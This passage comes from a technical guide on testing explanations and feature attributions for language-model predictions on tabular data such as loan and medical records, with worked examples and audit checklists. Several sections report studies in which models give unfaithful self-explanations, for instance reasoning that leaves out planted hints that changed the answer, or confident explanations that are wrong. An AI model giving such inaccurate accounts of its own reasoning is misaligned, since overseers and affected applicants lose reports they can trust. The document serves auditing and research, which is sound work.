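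In the study, the models also wrote a short explanation after each probability, so the explanation can't have influenced the probability. The published comparison uses the general labels, so it doesn't show whether the explanations of individual loans were any better.

### Rules that Claude stated for its own predictions

Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude Opus 4.6 for its predictions and its rule together. In each of their twenty tasks with two numbers per case, Claude received 160 labelled cases and had to classify 40 more. It also had to describe its rule in words and as a formula that a computer could run. The researchers used the formula to draw a boundary between the classes and compared its general shape with the true one:

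| Do the predictions match the data? | Does the stated rule match the data? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Largely | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

Claude's stated rule failed to match the data in 14 of the 20 tasks, but faithfulness depends on how the rule relates to Claude's predictions. In ten of those tasks the predictions were wrong too, so the rule could have described them accurately. The other four are better evidence of unfaithfulness. Claude's predictions largely followed the true pattern, so a rule that didn't match that pattern can't describe them well. Even in the six tasks where the rule matched the data, Claude may have reached its predictions in some other way and then described the pattern correctly.

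A direct test would be to apply each formula to the 40 cases and count how often it gave Claude's answer, but Garnelo and Czarnecki used the formulas only to draw the boundaries. Asking Claude for a formula may also have been unfair. In their other experiments, with two numbers per case, Claude's answers resembled those of methods that predict from nearby solved cases. Such methods have no short formula, so even a model that knew its own workings perfectly could have given only a rough one.

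### Models with known preferences

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained models to have preferences that common sense couldn't predict, then asked the models to report them.

The researchers began with 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The two options always differed in five numbers, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers gave each of the five numbers a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer a low ceiling as a high one. They then rescaled each option's numbers to a common range, multiplied each by its weight and added up the results. The character chose the option with the higher total.

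The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data. Afterwards the models made new choices, and a logistic regression on those choices estimated the weights the models were actually using. In separate prompts, the models had to state how heavily they weighted each attribute without stating a choice, so they couldn't read their preferences off their earlier answers. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and those in use:

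| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models had to guess the new weights, and their guesses were almost useless. Training on choices alone made the reports moderately accurate. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the best result for people reporting their own weights.

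These correlations still allow many errors. If both sets of weights followed a normal distribution around zero, the model would report the right direction for about 68% of attributes at a correlation of 0.54, and about 77% at 0.74. Most errors would be for attributes with small weights. The reports also describe a general preference, so to explain one choice between two flats, an analyst would still have to multiply each weight by the difference between the flats on that attribute.

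In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't explain. Accurate reports also came later in training than good choices. At one point in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The small models in the December study may therefore have been unsuitable for a test of self-knowledge, although nobody had trained them on preferences like these.

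### Whether the reports come from the decision itself

An accurate report doesn't have to come from the process that made the decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices may also have taught the models to describe themselves correctly without introspecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a critique of introspection research, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) consider the experiment's controls strong but also note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of real-time monitoring. In a loan decision, that stored knowledge could be out of date if unusual examples in the prompt change how the model uses late payments.

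Singh and colleagues also tested an earlier claim of introspection, based on models learning to predict labels computed from their own internal vectors. Simple classifiers that received only the input did as well or better. When the team removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common label. The models' original success therefore didn't require access to their internal states.

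Atkinson and colleagues looked for parts of the network used both to make choices and to report preferences. They trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair made good choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. Using integrated gradients, they scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the effect.

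This is good evidence that accurate reports can share a source with the decisions they describe. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so the scores can't yet establish this for an individual model. The preferences were also artificially simple, with five attributes and no interactions between them.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model will do with a similar case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions based mostly on rows from public tables, such as patients with possible heart disease. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Five other language models then tried to predict its answer for a real case that differed in at most two fields, first without the explanation and then with it.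 The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, the gain is 20%, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 30 points. The 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This comparison addresses the main worry, that explanations help only because they give plausible reasons, since another model can supply common sense just as easily.

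However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong when given them. The rate was about 7% for the leading models. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the new case had a different level of education, but no more common when it had a different sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues interpret this more as a sign that models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts than as an attempt to hide bias.

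These results are more encouraging than those of AlMarri and colleagues, but the test was different. It used explanations of specific cases, mostly from larger and newer models. It put numbers into ranges, such as "between 40 and 50 years old", and recorded only yes-or-no answers. An explanation could pass this test and still be useless for estimating how much the probability would change if the applicant earned 52 thousand instead of 42 thousand.

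### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is better evidence of how it computed that answer, because the answer depends on that text. Jang and colleagues found that the reasoning often contained the verdict that the final answer then repeated. But the text may leave out what made the model write that verdict.

Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint. In a loan prompt, the hint could be a note that a colleague expects this borrower to default. If adding the note changes the answer and the reasoning discusses only income and debt, the reasoning has left out a cause. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, models in such experiments used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts. The survey compares this with classic psychology experiments in which people confidently gave wrong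 explanations for their choices.

Mayne and colleagues object that these tests depend on a weakness that disappears as models improve, because a test provides no information about the reasoning of a model that ignores the hint. When they repeated their own test with reasoning texts in place of explanations, they again found that the texts helped to predict the model's answers. This finding is compatible with the results of the hint tests, because a text can describe the usual influence of age and blood pressure well enough to help predict answers and still leave out an improper influence in a particular case.

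Reasoning may also make later reports more accurate. When Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason before reporting its preferences, its reports stayed fairly accurate even at the stage of training when its reports without reasoning were poor. The researchers tried this with only one training run.

The hint experiments measure what models mention unprompted, while Plunkett and colleagues asked for specific weights. A model that leaves a field out of its reasoning might still report that field's influence when asked directly, and training can improve such reports. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations (2025)* fine-tuned models to name the input tokens that mattered for a decision, using the effect of removing each token on the decision as the correct answer. It reports that models often lack this ability at first but can acquire it with a little training. Users of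 a closed model usually have to rely on the developer's training.

### Turning an explanation into a test

A self-explanation is useful when it suggests an experiment that would otherwise be hard to choose. Suppose the explanation is that the debt ratio matters less for our applicant because the income is stable. Testing that pair for an interaction takes four prompts, while testing every pair in a 21-field application takes 232. If an explanation mentions a threshold, such as a debt ratio of 0.35, it shows where to sample the response curve more closely.

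It helps to ask for a claim that a second prompt can refute. For example, "with one late payment, the probability would be 0.45" is easier to check than "the late payments were important." The analyst should run the changed application in a new conversation, because the model might otherwise adjust its answer to match its claim. The analyst should also ask for the explanation after the prediction, because including the request in the original prompt may change the probability being explained.

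Fields that the explanation doesn't mention need testing too. Removing each of them in turn could reveal, for example, that the application number affected the prediction. Another easy check is to ask for the explanation several times. If the model lists the debt ratio as a reason in one answer and as irrelevant in the next, although the prompt and the probability are the same, at least one of the explanations is wrong.

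## Testing whether an attribution is correct

An attribution method always returns scores, whether or not they are right. Nobody has the correct scores for a real loan decision, so analysts check for specific faults instead. It makes sense to run the quickest tests first, such as recomputing the scores, because scores that change each time aren't worth testing further.

### Repeating the calculation

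The analyst keeps the prompt, the readout and the reference values the same, draws a new sample of subsets or orders, and computes the scores again. If late payments score 0.14 the first time and 0.04 the second, the sample was too small. *XU-RS* (2026), which traces a language model's uncertainty to the tokens of its prompt, varies the random seed and the number of samples. Varying the number is useful because the scores should change less as the sample grows. The repeat should also use new answers from the model, since reusing stored answers leaves out the variation in the readout.

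Attribution software may also run the network differently from normal use, for example by feeding it vectors instead of text. *XU-RS* therefore runs the reference prompt both normally and with the attribution settings. If the results differ, the scores explain a gap that doesn't occur in normal use.

Repeatable scores can still be wrong. TabSHAP's, for example, would differ from the Shapley values however large the sample was.

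### Rewording the prompt and reordering the fields

The next step is to compute the scores for several prompts that contain the same facts in different words or in a different order. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, give a standard measure for this kind of stability. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the scores φ among all inputs y within a distance r of the original input x:

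max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

Prompts have no natural distance between them, so an analyst can use a fixed list of rewordings and report the largest change among them.

Attribution scores may be unstable because of the model rather than the attribution method, since a new column order can also change the prediction. Measuring how much the prediction changes when one number is altered, in each version of the prompt, helps to identify the cause. Suppose the score for late payments ranges from 0.02 to 0.20 across wordings. If removing one late payment lowers the predicted probability by about 0.07 in every wording, the attribution is probably unstable. If that drop varies as widely as the scores, the model is unstable, and the scores may describe it correctly.

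A method that gave late payments a score of 0.14 for every applicant would be perfectly repeatable and stable, so further tests must check whether the scores depend on the model at all.

### Adding a field that shouldn't matter

An analyst can test whether a method gives high scores to fields the model ignores by adding a field of random digits, such as "form number: 58213", and scoring it along with the others. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) used this idea in a table benchmark where 15 of the 20 columns were pure noise. Several random fields are better than one because they show how far a score can differ from zero by chance. A real field that scores within that range may not affect the prediction either.

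With a language model, the analyst first has to check that the planted field is irrelevant by changing its digits and seeing whether the readout changes. If it does, a high score for the field is correct and the flaw is in the model, which may be what happened with the loan IDs in *Accept or Deny?*. The test also needs the scores from before any rescaling, because rescaled scores can include a zero by construction, as TabSHAP's final scores always do.

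Passing this test means the method didn't assign a false effect to the planted field. It is only weak evidence of how well the method divides credit among the fields that do affect the prediction.

### Scrambling what the model has learned

Sarpong and Commey describe two tests that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the network on data with shuffled labels. The attribution scores should change considerably in both cases, because the new network lacks what the original had learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images, failed both tests.

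Shapley values pass these tests too easily. They are computed from the network's readouts, which change when the network is scrambled, so the scores are almost certain to change too. The tests are more useful for gradients and attention weights, but the results still need interpretation. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which tested image models, warns that scores can look similar after randomisation because some of the input's structure survives in a random network.

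Users who can't change a closed model's weights can still test an attribution by swapping the field names in the prompt. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, putting the names on the wrong columns removed most of the benefit of having them, while changing the scale of the values removed only about a third, so swapping names is a stronger disturbance than changing units. If a swap changes how the readout responds to each value but leaves the attribution scores unchanged, the attribution has missed that change.

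A test of one part of a prompt should keep everything else in the prompt the same. *Beyond Correctness* shows why with Credit-g, a public dataset of loan applicants. A model ranked pairs of borrowers correctly 9 percentage points more often with the original feature names than with altered ones, which suggests that the original names helped. But it did 13 points worse with the original names than with a bare list of values. That list also lacked the rest of the template, so neither comparison isolates the benefit of the names. A fairer control keeps the template and replaces each name with a neutral label.

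### Deleting the most important fields first

If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring fields should change the prediction more than removing others. In a deletion test, the analyst removes the fields one by one, from highest score to lowest, and records the readout after each step.

Consider an invented model that starts at 0.20, adds 0.60 if the debt ratio is high or there are two late payments, and adds 0.05 if the income is low. For an applicant with all three problems, the Shapley values are 0.30 for the ratio, 0.30 for late payments and 0.05 for income. The table compares an order based on these values with one that starts with income:

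| Order of removal | Nothing removed | One field | Two fields | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, late payments, income | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Income, ratio, late payments | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

After one removal, the wrong order looks better, because either of the two main problems is enough to keep the probability high. Over the whole curve, the correct order does better, with a lower average (0.54 against 0.66). Analysts therefore usually compare the area under the curve instead of the first drop.

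Chaudhary and colleagues used this test to validate TabSHAP on the Adult Income and Heart Disease datasets. They removed up to ten fields from each test case in TabSHAP's order and tracked the average probability of the class the model originally predicted. For comparison, they also removed the fields in random order and in the order of XGBoost's Shapley values. They report that the probability fell most sharply with TabSHAP's order on both datasets. The paper shows this in graphs but gives no numbers for the gap, and it covers only one fine-tuned language model.

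The result is good evidence that TabSHAP's order is better than chance. Beating XGBoost's order is less impressive, because that order explains a different model, which agreed only moderately with the language model on the income data. A method that queries the language model directly ought to do better.

The test also favours TabSHAP because both remove fields in the same way. A method that defines absence differently could do worse even if its scores were correct. For example, a method that compares each value with a reference would rightly give our applicant's income a score close to zero if it were 58 thousand and the reference were 60 thousand. Deleting the income line might still change the probability a great deal, because the prompt would no longer state the applicant's income. Replacing the income with a placeholder wouldn't solve this, since Nan and colleagues warn that the word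 "unknown" can itself raise a model's estimate of disease risk.

Another difficulty is that TabSHAP's scores don't show whether a field counts for or against the predicted class. Removing a field that counts against that class raises the class's probability, so TabSHAP does worse on the test for correctly scoring the field as important.

### Prompts the model never trained on

Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their model on complete rows. After ten deletions, only three or four fields remain, and the model may react to the unusual prompt as well as to the missing facts. Deleting fields in random order partly controls for this, since it produces equally short prompts. But removing a central field may make a prompt more unusual than removing a minor one.

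*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of certain changes to the input within a stated tolerance and the model's training included inputs changed in that way. By this standard, the TabSHAP test would be more convincing if the fine-tuning data had contained prompts with missing fields.

A stricter method, ROAR, removes the top-ranked fields from the data and trains a new model on what is left. If accuracy falls much further than after removing random fields, the top-ranked fields contained information that the others couldn't replace. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it requires training a new model for each number of fields removed, and none of these is the model that made the decision.

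Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a gentler form of removal that keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 keep 2.4 of three tokens on average, while scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 keep only 0.6. Both sets rank the tokens in the same order, but the first appears to preserve the prediction better because it keeps more of the text.

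Huang and Chan corrected for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected number of tokens. They then compared attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their own gradient method did well when the test removed the important tokens, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them.

In another recent evaluation, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* reports that its method won all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11%. The comparisons cover every combination of five basic attribution methods, two question-answering datasets, two models and two scoring rules. Both scoring rules measure the effect of altering the input in order of importance, so any weakness in that approach would affect all 40 results. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method ranked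 highest by one test was often ranked lowest by another, and they recommend using several different kinds of test.

### Predicting the effect of new changes

Deletion tests mostly check the order of the fields. To check the size of the scores, the analyst can use them to predict the readout for combinations that played no part in the calculation. Suppose late payments score 0.14 and income scores 0.05. Replacing both with their reference values should then lower the probability by 0.19. If it actually falls by 0.25, the error is 0.06. The average squared error over many such changes is the attribution's infidelity:

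infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The result depends on which changes the analyst tries. Shifting the values slightly at random tests something different from removing whole fields, so the analyst should choose changes similar to the ones users care about.

A large error can occur even when the scores were calculated correctly. In the invented model with the two main problems, removing the late payments should lower the probability by 0.30 according to their Shapley value. But removing them has no effect while the debt ratio stays high, because the two fields interact.

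*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ran a related test on 116 internal features of a language model. It scored the features with three attribution methods, including a version of the Shapley value, then altered the features and measured the effects. In the part that used a linear model, the correlation between score and effect was 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The linear model's own weights did better on direction, at 0.41. The test did not cover fields in a prompt, but the result is a reason to test size and direction separately.

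Researchers can test self-explanations in the same way. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped other models predict the answers for new cases from tables. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit for two Qwen models in tests of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

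### Why agreement with experts is not a test

If a model relies on an irrelevant number, a faithful attribution should look wrong to an expert. Suppose a model relies on the form number when assessing a loan application. The correct attribution ranks the form number first, but a loan officer might find an incorrect one that ranks late payments first more convincing.

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, describe experiments in which this kind of trust caused harm. In one, people who could see a model's feature weights were worse at noticing its mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. In another, attributions led users to accept wrong predictions. They argue that people trust an explanation when it fits what they already believe, so expert approval measures how plausible an attribution is.

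Comparing the scores with those of a conventional model has the same weakness. The low agreement with LightGBM on loan data may mean only that the language models decide differently, and even high agreement wouldn't prove much, because an incorrect attribution can still give high scores to the fields that usually matter. AlMarri and colleagues made a better comparison by checking self-explanations against the language model's own Shapley values, since both concern the same model, but the Shapley values need testing first.

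Two attribution methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the typical rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They advise checking that the methods explain the same output, score the same units and use the same reference values, and that the samples are large enough, before treating a disagreement as a fault. A disagreement that remains after these checks is worth investigating.

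### Planting a known answer

The strongest evidence comes from a model whose correct attribution is known in advance. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) planted simple clues to the right label in text, then tested whether attribution methods ranked those clues near the top for BERT and LSTM models, two older kinds of language network. Some of the most popular settings did badly even with simple clues, while a method considered too simple worked remarkably well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) also modified datasets so that the correct attribution was known, and found several faults in attention and gradient scores.

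For numbers in a prompt, the test would have five steps:

1. Choose a random weight for each field, including some negative weights and some zeros, so that common sense is no help in guessing them.
2. Use the weights to label a large number of invented rows, and fine-tune the language model on those rows without ever showing it the weights.
3. Give the model new rows and fit a regression to its readouts, to find out which weights it actually learned.
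4. Calculate the correct score for each field, which is its learned weight times the difference between its value and the reference value.
5. Run the attribution method without the weights and compare its scores with the correct ones.

Suppose the regression in step 3 fits well and the readout is the gap between the logits of "Yes" and "No". The comparison for one applicant might look like this:

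| Field | Learned weight | Value | Reference value | Correct score | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | −0.02 | 42 | 60 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Debt ratio | 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Late payments | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Form number | 0 | 58213 | 10467 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Both sets of scores add up to 1.54 and rank the fields in the same order, so checking the total would not reveal an error. Only comparing the scores with the known answer shows that the debt ratio's score is 39% too high. *AGOP-IxG* calculated its correct scores in nearly the same way, but for a small conventional neural network trained directly on the numbers.

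Plunkett and colleagues came close to the full design when they trained random preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The weights the two models learned had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the intended weights account for only about 71% and 76% of the variation in the learned ones. Step 3 is necessary because even a perfect attribution would differ somewhat from the intended weights. The learned weights are themselves estimated from 50 choices per character, so no method could match them exactly.

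Plunkett and colleagues used these weights to judge the models' self-reports, not to test an attribution method. Their code and data are public, so someone could repeat the fine-tuning and run a Shapley method on the same choices. Chaudhary and colleagues didn't test TabSHAP against known weights.

Methods that delete fields are harder to test this way. The planted weights determine the right answer when an income of 60 thousand replaces one of 42 thousand, but not when the income line is deleted. The fine-tuning data would have to include incomplete rows and a rule for labelling them. A method may recover simple weights but fail when fields interact, so some planted rules should include interactions. Even then, the test validates the method only on the fine-tuned model, and a lender's own model may use its fields in more complicated ways.

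### What an auditor should ask for

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, from the output being explained to the known weaknesses of the method. Their example for a conventional credit model states the number of reference rows (1,000) and warns that income and debt ratio are correlated. A language model needs a few more entries, because the exact wording and the readout also affect the scores. Here is an invented record for a loan application with 12 fields:

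| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, date, temperature 0, no reasoning before the answer |
| Prompt | Full text as sent, including instructions, in-context examples, field order and spacing |
| Readout | Probability of all "Yes" tokens divided by that of all "Yes" and "No" tokens, which together had 0.97 |
| Prediction | 0.52, the number the lender used |
| Reference values | A named reference applicant, for whom the readout is 0.22 |
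| Method and calls | Shapley values from 20 random orders, 20 × 13 = 260 calls |
| Scores with 95% error bars | Late payments 0.14 ± 0.03, debt ratio 0.09 ± 0.03, income 0.05 ± 0.02, the other nine fields 0.02 in total |
| Repeat with 20 new orders | Same top three, largest change 0.03 |
| Three other wordings | Late payments always first, debt ratio and income swap places once |
| Irrelevant field | Form number 0.00 ± 0.01, and changing its digits doesn't move the readout |
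| Swapped field names | Scores change along with the sensitivities |
| Deletion test | Replacing the top three fields lowers the readout to 0.25, replacing three random fields lowers it to 0.45 on average |
| New changes | Average error of 0.04 on 30 new combinations, compared with 0.10 if every field had the same score |
| Known answer | Tested on an open model with planted weights, not on the lender's model |
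| Known weaknesses | Income and debt ratio are related, so some combinations are unrealistic |

The scores add up to 0.30, the difference between 0.52 and 0.22. An auditor could accept both late payments and debt ratio as main reasons for the decision, but should be cautious about a claim that one mattered more, because their error bars overlap slightly. The order of debt ratio and income is even less certain because it depends on the wording.

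Together, the tests take far more calls than the attribution. Repeating the attribution, running it with each of the three wordings, and running it with the names swapped take 260 calls each, or 1,300 in total. The deletion test takes 21 calls if the lender tries 20 random sets of fields, and the new combinations take 30. These figures exclude the calls that check the form number. A lender could run the name swap and the known-answer test once for each version of its system, and repeat the tests that need fewer calls for each applicant whose decision it has to explain.

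## Replacing the model's answer with one whose parts can be read

Attributions need so much testing because nobody can read the language model's own calculation. A lender can avoid some of this testing by using a prediction that people can read, such as a sum with one term for each field. The lender can fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the language model's predictions, and read the surrogate instead. Or it can have the language model judge each field separately and add up the results to make a new prediction.

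### Fitting a regression to the predictions

Hegselmann and colleagues fitted a surrogate in 2022, as a side experiment in their work on TabLLM. They had T0, a language model with 11 billion parameters, predict from census data whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars. T0 saw no solved cases. They then fitted a logistic regression to T0's predictions and compared it with one fitted to people's actual incomes. These are some of the weights:

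| Feature | Regression on T0's predictions | Regression on actual incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains | 5.31 | 2.39 |
| Master's degree | 4.62 | 1.46 |
| Doctorate | 3.41 | 2.07 |
| Job in farming or fishing | −3.85 | −0.98 |
| Unpaid work | −4.42 | −0.17 |

Both regressions ranked capital gains and higher degrees near the top of the 106 features. But the surrogate gave a master's degree more weight than a doctorate, while the regression on actual incomes did the opposite. Unpaid work had the most negative weight in the surrogate but hardly mattered in the other regression. The surrogate's weights are larger overall, probably because T0's predictions depend only on the fields, while real incomes also differ between people with identical fields. The order of the weights is therefore safer to compare than their size.

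They also fitted a surrogate with 14,105 features to T0's predictions of death among insured patients over 70. The five features with the highest weights were all associated with a higher death rate in the data. One form of osteoarthritis had a strongly negative weight, although patients with it died 1.23 times as often as others. T0 may have been wrong about osteoarthritis, but that ratio doesn't account for differences in age or other illnesses, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the negative weight.

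These comparisons test what T0 knew about incomes and diseases. To find out whether the surrogate describes T0, an analyst has to check how often the two agree on cases that played no part in the fitting. Even then, good agreement overall can hide errors about a single applicant. Take the invented model that outputs 0.8 if the debt ratio is high or there are two late payments. A linear surrogate fitted to its four possible outputs looks like this:

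| | Neither problem | Ratio only | Late payments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Surrogate | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The surrogate's output is always within 0.15 of the model's and on the same side of 0.5. But for an applicant with both problems, the surrogate predicts that clearing up the late payments would lower the risk by 0.30, when the model's output wouldn't change.

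### Searching for a model that predicts like Claude

Garnelo and Czarnecki also looked for a readable stand-in for Claude Opus 4.6. They trained 252 versions of conventional models, including regressions, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and small neural networks, on the same solved rows that Claude received. They then ranked the versions by how often they gave Claude's answer. A close match would suggest that Claude follows a similar rule.

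The search succeeded in the tasks with two numbers per case, where it found the 91.6% match with a Gaussian process mentioned earlier. The next four closest models were also Gaussian processes. The closest matches for Qwen3-235B, the only other language model tested, also predicted from distances between cases. The natural explanation for such a prediction is a list of similar cases ("this applicant resembles these three, who all defaulted") rather than a list of weights.

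The search failed on the main collection of nine real tables and two artificial ones, where the best model agreed with Claude only 64.8% of the time. The 30 best models all reached at least 64.0%, although they came from different families. Claude was right about 64% of the time on these tables, so a model that always gave the correct answer would have agreed with it about as often. None of the 252 models seems to have captured much of what is particular to Claude, especially its mistakes.

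Claude might still be following an ordinary rule and guessing more often as tables get wider. To test this, Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced some of each model's predictions with the most common class, with a probability that depended on the number of columns d:

probability of a guess = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × d + b)))

With a = 0.1 and b = −3, for example, the model would guess 12% of the time with 10 columns and 73% of the time with 40. They chose a and b separately for each model to match Claude as closely as possible. Adding guessing raised the 30 best models' agreement with Claude by 0.38 percentage points on average and by at most 0.64. Random guessing of this kind therefore doesn't explain Claude's predictions, though a more structured form of guessing might.

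The 64.8% doesn't rule out a good surrogate. The 252 models learned from the correct answers, while Hegselmann and colleagues fitted their regression to T0's own predictions, which gives a surrogate a better chance of reproducing the model's mistakes. Claude's answers were also partly random, and on these larger tables no majority vote reduced the randomness. If two runs on the same table would match on only 80% of rows, no surrogate could be expected to match Claude's answers much more often than that.

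### Adding columns by mixing the old ones

The number of columns is the most likely reason why the search worked in one setting and failed in the other. To test its effect on accuracy, Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projections, which turn a table into one with a chosen number of columns. Each new column is a weighted sum of all the old ones, with random weights. For the loan row, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 would give

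0.5 × 42 + 0.2 × 0.31 + 0.8 × 2 = 22.66

and another set of weights would give the next column. They made versions of each table with 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, up to the original number. A wider version preserves more of the original information, so a method that can use all the columns should do better on it, or at least no worse.

As columns were added, all eight conventional methods stayed level or improved, but Claude got worse. Its score fell by 0.009 per column, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the most common class and 1 is the best conventional result on the original table. At that rate, 30 more columns would lower it by 0.27. From about 16 columns, Claude did no better on most tables than always choosing the most common class. The expanded two-number tasks had shown the same pattern, so a peculiarity of the real tables is unlikely to be the cause.

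This is bad news for a lender, because a surrogate is easiest to find for predictions from two numbers, where it is least needed. But unlike a loan prompt, the experiment had no meaningful column names. The headings were only numbers even before the columns were mixed, and a mixture of income, debt ratio and late payments has no meaningful name. Ma and colleagues found that real names improve predictions a great deal when there are few solved cases. The experiment therefore shows how Claude learns from numbers without names, and its results may have little bearing on an application with twenty familiar fields.

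The projection results also come from one language model, tested on small tables without tools or fine-tuning. Garnelo works for Fundamental, which makes a neural network for tables called Nexus, and the paper recommends such networks over language models. The paper includes its main prompt and the code for its artificial data, so others can check the result on newer models.

### Building a probability from contributions

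PRISM, which Nan and colleagues published in January 2026, doesn't try to imitate the language model's answer. It replaces that answer with a sum of Shapley values. To find the contribution of a patient's age to the risk of a stroke, it works as follows:

1. Put the patient's fields in a random order and keep only those that come before age.
2. Describe two people in the same prompt, one with just those fields and one with the age added, and ask for the probability of a stroke for each.
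3. Convert both probabilities into logits and subtract the first from the second.
4. Repeat this with new random orders and average the differences.

If the two answers are 0.20 and 0.30, for example, their logits are −1.39 and −0.85, a difference of 0.54. PRISM does this for every field, adds the contributions to a starting logit, and converts the total into a probability.

Nan and colleagues put both people in one prompt because they expect language models to compare cases better than they judge a single case, and they cite studies of ranking tasks that support this. For tables, they fill in the missing fields from a reference person and put all the pairs for one field into a single prompt. This saves prompts, but it also shows the model exactly which value differs between the two rows. The model may react more strongly to that difference than it would to the same value in an ordinary application.

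The first of their stroke examples is an 82-year-old woman:

| Field | Patient | Reference person | Contribution (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Yes | No | 1.64 |
| Age | 82 | 40 | 1.17 |
| Smoking | Smokes | Never smoked | 0.85 |
| Heart disease | Yes | No | 0.66 |
| Sex | Female | Male | −0.08 |
| Five other fields | | | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | 4.24 |

The starting logit is −4.595, which gives

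−4.595 + 4.24 = −0.355

and a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.355) = 0.41. The patient did have a stroke. Anyone can repeat this arithmetic, just as with the logistic regression for the loan applicant.

### Where the sum starts

The −4.595 corresponds to a probability of 1%, and it affects the result more than any of the fields. The paper contains two other numbers that could have taken its place. When the researchers asked a language model five times about the reference person, the average answer was 0.1%. In the full stroke dataset, 4.87% of patients had had a stroke. With the same contributions, the three starting points lead to very different predictions:

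| Starting probability | Starting logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.06 |
| 1% | −4.60 | 0.41 |
| 4.87% | −2.97 | 0.78 |

The contributions compare the patient with the reference person, so the sum should start from the reference person's risk. An average over all patients is probably too high for a healthy 40-year-old. Nan and colleagues point out that the starting value doesn't affect their accuracy scores, because it shifts everyone's logit equally, leaving the ranking unchanged. But a doctor or lender who acts on the probability itself needs an accurate starting value, and setting one requires reliable data on the reference case.

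### Contributions that are hard to explain

A field's contribution can differ between people for good reasons. In the loan data, an income above $120,000 lowered the default logit by 0.65 on average when the loan was over $30,000, but by only 0.26 when it was under $10,000. This makes sense because a high income matters more for repaying a large loan.

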